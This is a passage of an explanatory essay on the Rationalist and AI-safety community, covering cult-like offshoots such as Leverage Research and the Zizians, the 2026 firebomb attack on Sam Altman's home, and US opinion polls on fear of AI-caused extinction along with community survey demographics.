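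In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in First Monday the same month, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field produces knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They found overlapping communities that recruit people, fund them and supply the ideas they work on, and concluded that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have become hard to separate. Careers, prizes and favourite questions are not signs of a religion, since every scientific field has them. But where the same small circle also decides who gets funding and which arguments count as good, an outsider has reason to look for an independent check.

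### Why some Rationalist groups went wrong

The most detailed account of cult-like groups in the community is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist, published in Asterisk magazine in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people about these groups, including exes and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Those connections got Brennan unusually frank answers, but they may also have made it harder to be detached.

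Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs but finds the community as a whole "remarkably functional". One was Leverage Research, an independent research organisation that developed a theory meant to explain all of human psychology. Its staff put one another through "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They also lived together, dated one another and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and handling their mail. Some began to speak of "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that spread between people, then came to believe in the occult literally. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals. People who had been there told Brennan that no single leader was to blame and that some teams stayed more or less normal to the end.

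Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did depend on its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. He persuaded followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to help him was therefore worthwhile. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader consulted several others and sent the one who agreed with him to change the objector's mind.

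Many scholars of abusive groups treat a group's beliefs as an excuse for control that depends on isolation, threats or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the main problem in their case. Rationalists admire people who act on whatever an argument implies and people who are willing to break with convention. Someone with both habits and a bad theory can do a lot of damage. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that Rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often end up deferring to someone else.

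Brennan thinks fear of AI contributes too. If humanity is about to die out, it is hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. People without those skills may spend years trying to fix their own minds, or join any project that promises them a part in saving the world.

The same belief helped some people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early Rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on him learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Brennan's explanation is that healthy groups had practical goals, such as getting a job or writing papers, while the harmful ones spent their days discussing psychology and one another. This is plausible and fits both Benton House and the better teams at Leverage,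 but Brennan came up with it after hearing how each group had turned out.

Brennan thinks the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clearer thinking, never came close to what happened at Leverage. CFAR sometimes mixed developing its courses with managing people and giving them therapy. But it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, spending about an hour with each, and dropped the techniques that didn't help.

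Taylor's own account, posted on LessWrong in 2021, is darker. She had worked at MIRI, and she described a psychotic episode that she connected with the secrecy and the sense of enormous stakes around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander replied that a smaller circle she belonged to deserved more of the blame. One person's experience can't settle which was more responsible. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional", but nobody seems to have counted how often such breakdowns happen among Rationalists or in comparable groups.

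### The Zizians

The most notorious group is nicknamed after Ziz, the online name of Jack LaSota. Its members were vegan, anarchist and interested in AI, and reporters link them to six deaths. The dead include David Maland, a Border Patrol agent who was shot during a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025, and Curtis Lind, a California landlord and the main witness in a case against several members. Police found two more of the dead, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member, shot in their home near Philadelphia.

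Max Read, in a newsletter on the Zizians, writes of "at least six murders", which is an overstatement because one of the six was a member who died in the Vermont gunfight. The criminal cases were also unresolved early in 2026, when WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Scolforo and Whittle (2026) report that one was released on bail in Maryland that February.

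Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing Maland and want the death penalty. Youngblut pleaded not guilty, according to WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025). In a 20-page handwritten letter to the world, the Zajkos' daughter, Michelle, denied killing them, according to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*. She and LaSota faced trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland.

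Brennan blames the violence on an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions), under which members should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for it long before anyone died. The man prosecutors accuse of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, so a leader's day-to-day control can't easily explain what he allegedly did. But Brennan admits that the account is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

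If Brennan is right, the Zizians are better evidence that acting on abstract arguments, whatever the subject, can be dangerous than that fear of AI makes people violent. The victims were a landlord, a border agent and a couple in suburban Pennsylvania, none of whom had anything to do with building AI. Ian Leslie, a writer outside the community, notes that most Rationalists are appalled by the group.

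### How well the cult comparison fits

The comparison with religion involves five features that can be checked separately. Rationalists as a whole show some of them weakly, and the small groups show several strongly.

| Feature | Rationalists in general | The most troubled groups | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder with special authority | Partly | Black Lotus, but not Leverage | Psychoanalysis under Freud |
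| A prophecy with a date | Forecasts, with dates that move | Not central | Forecasts of famine or climate change |
| Salvation by a few | Strong in the early writings | Yes | Revolutionary parties |
| High demands on members | Rarely | Yes | Start-ups, election campaigns |
| High costs of leaving | Low for readers, higher for people who work in the field | Yes | Armies, academic careers |

Several interviewees told Brennan that Yudkowsky's Sequences contain the raw material for a cult. The Sequences seem to promise that readers can learn to think so well that they will solve their problems and join a small elite who shape humanity's future. But Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult. He has stayed out of community-building since the first group house, and he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. His followers don't even accept his main conclusion as he states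 it, which would be a problem for a religious leader. Alexander, the best known of them, puts the chance of extinction at about one in three, much lower than Yudkowsky does.

Predicted dates complicate the comparison with religion. Thelot mentions a list of dates on which people have predicted the apocalypse, and a reader could easily add *AI 2027* to it. But failed prophets usually move their dates after the day has passed, whereas Kokotajlo moved his nearly two years before it arrived, as a weather forecaster might. Yudkowsky's argument has no date, because it concerns what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence. This means it can't miss a deadline, but also that no number of uneventful years could refute it.

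The comparison with religion fits best on the idea that a few people will save everyone. Brennan points to the lone heroes of the Sequences and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. But Yudkowsky's catastrophe would kill believers, even lifelong donors to MIRI, along with everyone else. And now that MIRI is asking for a ban, the rescue it hopes for would have to come from governments and their voters.

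Most Rationalists can leave the community by logging off. Leaving is harder for people whose jobs, housing and friends all depend on it. Leverage also supplied therapy and romance, and some people found themselves helpless after they left. Other Rationalists unintentionally made this worse. Leverage's staff stopped going to parties because they had to keep defending their employer there. Brennan advises Rationalists to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to stay friends with people in a troubled group instead of attacking them.

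### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police say that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. They arrested him there. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), federal officials allege that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and an "anti-AI document".

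The evidence about motive comes largely from that document. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) quotes "our impending extinction" from the federal complaint, and prosecutors say the papers also listed the names and addresses of AI executives. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) also alleges that the defendant travelled to California to kill Altman. He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He has pleaded not guilty.

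Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking that at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police were also trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped him, and who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports gunfire at Altman's home a few days after the firebomb, when Moreno-Gama was already under arrest.

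If the prosecutors are right about the document, he feared extinction from AI, as he had told Longview's reporters months earlier. That doesn't show how much the fear contributed and how much the illness did. Delusional people often build on whatever frightening ideas are around, but those ideas may still determine whom they attack.

His ties to organised groups seem slight. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a hostile commentary from Garry's List, says he "held six community roles within PauseAI". A Discord role can be just a label on a user's account, so both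 statements may be true, but the second would probably lead readers to think he was an organiser.

Garry's List calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI and a similarly named group, Stop AI, both condemned the attack and said the attacker had never been a member. Millions of people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and very few have attacked anybody, so "predictable" is hard to defend. It is fairer to say that warnings of extinction, like warnings about abortion or climate change, will reach some unstable people, and that those who issue them have a particular duty to say that violence is wrong.

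### Whether any of this bears on the claim

Rationalists reply that where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a single dense beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis, when they should have judged it by observations of galaxies. Similarly, the loss-of-control argument could be sound even if everyone who first made it had longed for the apocalypse. Geraci himself leaves open whether the predictions he studied are accurate.

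The worry also extends far beyond the community. Hinton and Bengio share it, and their understanding of neural networks comes from their own research. Many of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed also saw a real chance of catastrophe. The social life of Bay Area Rationalists probably doesn't explain why all of these people are concerned. Some may have picked up the argument from Rationalist writings, but they had the expertise to notice serious flaws in it.

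Critics reasonably reply that people rely on the Rationalists' judgement as well as their argument. Although anyone can examine the argument's four steps, hardly anyone can check whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 95%, so a listener who accepts such a number is trusting somebody's judgement. Critics can then fairly ask how good that person's judgement has been elsewhere. Several small groups that set out to reason better than everyone else ended up believing in demons or, if prosecutors are right, killing people.

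The Rationalists' record is mixed. Brennan points out that they were early to take both COVID-19 and AI seriously, and that their clearest successes concern events in the outside world, while their worst failures concern human psychology. If that is right, their predictions about what AI systems will be able to do deserve more weight than their predictions about how governments, companies and frightened people will respond.

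Brennan also offers a rule that critics could apply to the fear of AI itself. The longer and more abstract a chain of reasoning is, the less one should believe it, especially if it concludes that something is so important that nothing else matters. The loss-of-control argument is fairly long and abstract, and some people draw that conclusion from it. Brennan, who thinks the Rationalists were right to warn about AI, doesn't recommend dropping the argument. But the rule is a good reason to give more weight to the steps researchers can test on existing systems, such as whether training produces unintended aims, than to those they can't test until it is too late.

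## Opinion polls: how many people share the worry

Fear that AI could end humanity extends far beyond the Rationalists, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked about it most often. In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who agreed with some version of the worry ranged from 27% to 73%, probably mostly because the questions differed.

### American opinion in September 2026

Five national polls covered AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Two of them asked directly about humanity's survival.

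The higher figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In this survey of American adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Politico's poll, conducted online by the London firm Public First from 13 to 15 September, instead asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total, 63%, was rounded up to two-thirds in news reports. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small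 risk or none. His headline overstates the result, because a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

The other three polls asked about AI more broadly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The Economist and the polling firm YouGov asked from 18 to 21 September how serious the risks of AI are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

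Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone who mainly fears deepfakes could give the same answers, so these figures don't measure how many people expect extinction.

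In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing for their products. However, in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why one poll finds 27% and another 73%

The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll differs from Quinnipiac's in wording, respondents and dates.

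The most obvious difference is between "likely" and "concerned", but the word "likely" alone can't explain the 27%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could well be concerned about it without calling it likely. But when YouGov asked the same 1,000 people both questions in April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 found that 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Both of these polls let people answer "somewhat likely", though, and some may choose that for a risk they would put at one in five.

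The claims also differ in strength. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" human survival. That wording requires only a possible threat, so even someone confident that humanity will survive could honestly say they are concerned. The Argument's poll asked voters whether extinction itself was likely. This difference is probably the largest single reason for the gap, though no poll has tested both claims on the same people at the same time.

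The share of people who call extinction from AI likely can be much lower when the question sets a time limit. On 14 April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When a question gives no date, two people who both answer "likely" may be thinking of dates as far apart as 2030 and 2300.

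The Argument polled registered voters, a narrower group than all adults, but that difference can't account for much of the gap. If a quarter of adults are unregistered, including them would raise its figure from 27% to only about 45%, even if every one of them thought extinction likely.

The alarm over Coxon's resignation may also have raised the level of worry Quinnipiac found, since The Argument polled three months before the resignation and Quinnipiac a few weeks after it. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that people didn't become more negative about AI in general. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports, and in September 53% did. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since the September news was about extinction. But Yahoo got its 53% almost a year earlier, so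 a majority could give a worried answer even without the resignation.

Politico's poll is the clearest evidence that wording matters more than the date, because it can give a figure of 17%, 37% or 63% for the same people on the same days, depending on which answers one counts.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
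| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI destroys humanity | Yahoo News, October 2025 | 53% |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% |
| A significant risk, or almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 37% |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
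| Almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 17% |

The share of Americans who express clear alarm varies less between polls than the headline figures do, ranging from a sixth to two-fifths. Another quarter to a third give a milder answer, which a headline figure may or may not include.

### How firm the answers are

When pollsters suggest that AI could kill everyone, they may also prompt people to agree. YouGov was criticised for this in 2023 and responded by testing for the effect.

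On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics thought the two questions just before it had primed respondents, since one was about AI overtaking human intelligence and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov therefore ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about risks to later in the survey. It listed AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and it didn't ask the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, so the earlier questions had not produced the result.

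Other answers in the second poll are a reason for caution. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about AI ending it, although anyone with that concern should also be concerned about the human race ending at all. YouGov attributes the difference to people being more likely to express concern when a cause is named. The poll also found that 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years for any reason.

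The alien invasion on YouGov's list is perhaps the most useful comparison. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end humanity, and a quarter called it at least somewhat likely. Some of them may have meant it, but many were probably being agreeable or joking. The 46% for AI is far higher, so most of it can't come from answers like these. Such answers could explain more of the result in polls where about a quarter of Americans expect extinction from AI, because that share is about the same as the one for aliens.

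In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of respondents were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. YouGov didn't specify which technology, but many of those concerned presumably had AI in mind.

### Whether the worry has grown

Polls can show that fear is growing only if they ask the same question at different dates. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. Among polling questions about extinction, YouGov's 2023 question has the longest record.

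| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The November figures come from YouGov (2023) and the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024 were concerned about the same possibility.

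Concern was high in the months after ChatGPT's release, fell by about ten points over the next two years, and then recovered most of the loss. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just large enough to be more than chance, given a margin of error of about four points on the June figure. The series shows growing concern only if it starts in 2025, because concern was still no higher than in 2023.

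YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, the overall share must now be higher than in 2023.

General dislike of AI has followed a different course. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring of 2026, so the rise seems to have stopped. Responses to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life show a similar pattern, rising 11 points in the year to March 2026 and changing little after that.

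The most careful repeated survey is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 of them answered both times. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 40%, a change well within the range of chance. Meanwhile, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. This growing anger over data centres, in the last months before the September alarm, has little to do with Yudkowsky. The survey didn't ask about extinction.

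### Agreement without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That means only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause extinction and ranked it among their top issues. About one in 13 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that expecting extinction makes hardly any difference to how high a voter ranks AI, and that most of the 6% care about AI for some other reason, such as jobs.

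Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. He compares the situation with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that voters won't rank AI higher without a crisis.

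The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", is unfair to them. Someone can care a lot about AI and still rank it third, behind rent and health care. Most people also have no obvious way to act on a fear of extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that he couldn't do anything to control AI. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

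People also fear other catastrophes without giving them much thought. Nuclear weapons have rarely decided an American election since the Cold War ended, yet in April 2023, 66% of people were concerned about them ending humanity, and 53% were concerned about a pandemic doing so. AI came fifth of the nine causes on YouGov's list, behind these two, world war and climate change. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

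The results also depend on how pollsters ask about worry. In the same month that YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI little or not at all. Both can be true, because people who hardly ever think about AI will still say that the prospect of it killing everyone concerns them. Using AI doesn't seem to conflict with fearing it. In the Yahoo poll, where most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

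The Argument's 6% figure dates from before the September alarm, and the share may well be higher now. But a politician who saw only the 73% figure could badly overestimate how many votes they would win by working to prevent extinction.

### Fear of people more than of machines

The Rationalist argument is about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, including those of their makers. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

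So we can't assume that all of the 73% who are concerned about human survival share Yudkowsky's view. Many of them are probably worried about a hostile government or a terrorist using a capable AI. They agree with the Rationalists that AI could be deadly, but for a different reason, which calls for different remedies. Keeping AI away from dangerous people would not help if the system itself were the danger. And someone who fears only bad users might accept a trustworthy government building a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky would still oppose.

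Quinnipiac made people choose between the two fears, so the 52% may include people who were almost as afraid of losing control. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. People inside the field also fear misuse, and most of the leaders surveyed at the February 2026 gathering wanted more work on one form of it.

People's own words suggest more ordinary fears. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which covers over 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, found that two-thirds don't trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons are that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it and that it isn't controlled and regulated enough. The last reason overlaps with the Rationalist worry. The first is almost the opposite of that worry, because an AI that keeps getting facts wrong sounds less dangerous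 than one that is smarter than everyone.

Many Americans also don't seem to expect AI to improve much, although the first step of the loss-of-control argument requires it to. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks today and how it would compare in ten years.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
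| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The two columns are almost the same. A Rationalist would expect the second to be close to 100% in every row, or would say that humanity may be extinct in ten years. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, by contrast, about two-thirds of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Perhaps people accept superintelligence as a general idea but don't apply it when asked about a particular job. Either way, few of those who say they fear extinction are likely to have reached that view through the four steps.

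There are few sound polls on extinction from other countries. The nearest British material is a set of YouGov interviews on attitudes to AI, in which 32% of participants raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes. One man over 55, talking about manipulated news, predicted that it would "all end in chaos". The interviews can't be used to judge whether British people fear extinction more or less than Americans do, because they were not a poll on that subject.

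### How much people want to slow AI down

More people support slowing AI development than stopping it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

In Politico's poll, which offered only two options, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Many people who would have chosen a slowdown presumably picked the pause as the closer option. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll is therefore a better estimate of support for a position like MIRI's, though MIRI's demand is stricter.

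Even more people support rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development, and 9% opposed them. People don't need to believe AI will cause extinction to support standards, since those who worry about children or privacy want them too.

In 2023 YouGov tested whether question wording affected support for a pause in AI development. Its first April poll described the open letter asking for a six-month pause, including the signatories' fears, and found 69% in favour and 13% against. In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question.

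| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its fears and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

The arguments made almost no difference. The version that described only the letter and the fears in it got eight points less support than the same wording had about a week earlier, when the letter was fresher news and different questions came before it. Since the same wording can get such different results, any explanation for a change of a few points between two polls is uncertain.

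### Party, age and other differences

In 2023, fear of extinction from AI was not a partisan issue in the United States, though conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. By September 2026, liberals were more concerned than conservatives by 17 points.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast. The gap was about as wide in the Economist/YouGov poll, at 24 points, but neither the AP question nor the Economist/YouGov question mentioned extinction.

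These differences may partly reflect what people think of President Trump, who has dismissed the fear of extinction and opposes slowing down AI. His position gives Democrats who distrust him a new reason to worry and Republicans who like him a reason not to. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, before he returned to office, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

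Even so, voters of both parties share the worry. Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause, while 40% wanted development to continue, which is the president's position. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

In 2023, age made a larger difference than party. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Young people were also more concerned about extinction in general, and 30% of them thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. But young and old feared nuclear weapons and world war equally, while the age gap for asteroids and alien invasion was about as large as the one for AI. This may be because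 older people take seriously the dangers they grew up with and are more sceptical of the rest.

The age difference persists in 2026 on broader questions. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or over. Older people should be the more pessimistic group if the Rationalists' fear were simply the suspicion that older people often have of new technology.

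Women are generally more negative about AI than men, though most of the evidence concerns AI as a whole rather than fear of extinction. The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces a report on a March NBC News poll in which negative views of AI exceeded positive ones by 41 points among women aged 18 to 49, while positive views led by 2 points among men over 50, so the comparison mixes sex with age. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April and found that 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, a figure that combines sex with education. Neither poll can show how much education matters to fear of extinction.

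Such categories may not matter much. In October 2025, Travis M. asked Americans about 16 concerns over AI for the site behind the podcast Clearer Thinking. All the demographic factors in the model together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Spirituality and being a woman were weakly linked to concern, and political alignment had no statistically significant link. The partisan gap on extinction a year later may be new, or it may be specific to that question.

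People who use AI a lot tend to like it more, but they don't seem to fear extinction less. In the Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But in 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI shared that concern, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed.

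Age probably explains part of the link between using AI and worrying about extinction, because young people do more of both. Experience may also contribute, since people who have watched a chatbot do their job can more easily imagine one that does everything. Working in technology probably makes little difference. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

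## Who joins the cause, and why

Most people who tell a pollster that AI could end humanity do nothing more about it. Far fewer read the Rationalists for years, give money or change careers because of the danger, and those who do differ a lot from the general public. Most of the evidence about them comes from surveys their own communities run.

### What the community surveys show

The latest figures come from LessWrong's 2024 census, the 2025 reader survey for Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and the 2024 EA Survey, which 2,078 effective altruists answered. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such polls, lists a December 2025 census but no results from it. Screwtape, the pseudonymous organiser of the LessWrong census, compared ACX readers with the American public in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), using American figures from the General Social Survey, a long-running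 academic poll.

| | LessWrong, 2024 | ACX readers, 2025 | Effective altruists, 2024 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32 | 38 | 32 | 50 |
| Male | 92% | 88% | 69% | 45% |
| White | 82% | 87% | 75% | 70% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 70% | 88% | Not reported | 36% |
| No religion | 89% | 77% | Not asked | 27% |
| Politics | Liberal 36%, libertarian 28%, conservative 5% | Democrat 65%, Republican 10% | Left 70%, right 5% | Democrat 28%, Republican 26% |

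The figures in the American column are approximate. Screwtape, who was new to the method, had an AI model write much of the analysis code, and the column has a higher share of women than the country does, probably because nobody weighted the answers. Also, about half of the LessWrong respondents live outside the United States. Problems like these couldn't produce gaps as wide as those in sex, education and religion.

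Most LessWrong respondents who gave a field work in or study computing: 37% practical computing, 15% AI and 6% academic computer science. Finance and economics come next, at 6%. Alignment researchers are younger than the LessWrong respondents and just as likely to be male. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 of these researchers and about 250 effective altruists in spring 2024 and published the results on the EA Forum. Most of the researchers were under 30, men outnumbered women almost nine to one, and only four people called themselves conservative.

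Some parts of the usual portrait of Rationalists are inaccurate. In the LessWrong census, 55% of respondents preferred monogamy and 20% preferred polyamory, while about 6% had more than one partner. ACX readers are about as likely to be married as other Americans.

Not all Rationalists fear AI. On a five-point scale of worry about existential risk from AI, 43% of ACX readers were on the worried side, 35% on the unworried side and 22% in the middle. On LessWrong, 24% considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. Asked in the census for the probability of a global catastrophe, respondents gave a median answer of 30%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 65%. The question covered catastrophes from any cause, so a respondent's estimate for AI alone could be much lower. Even among AE Studio's alignment researchers, only about two-thirds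 supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development.

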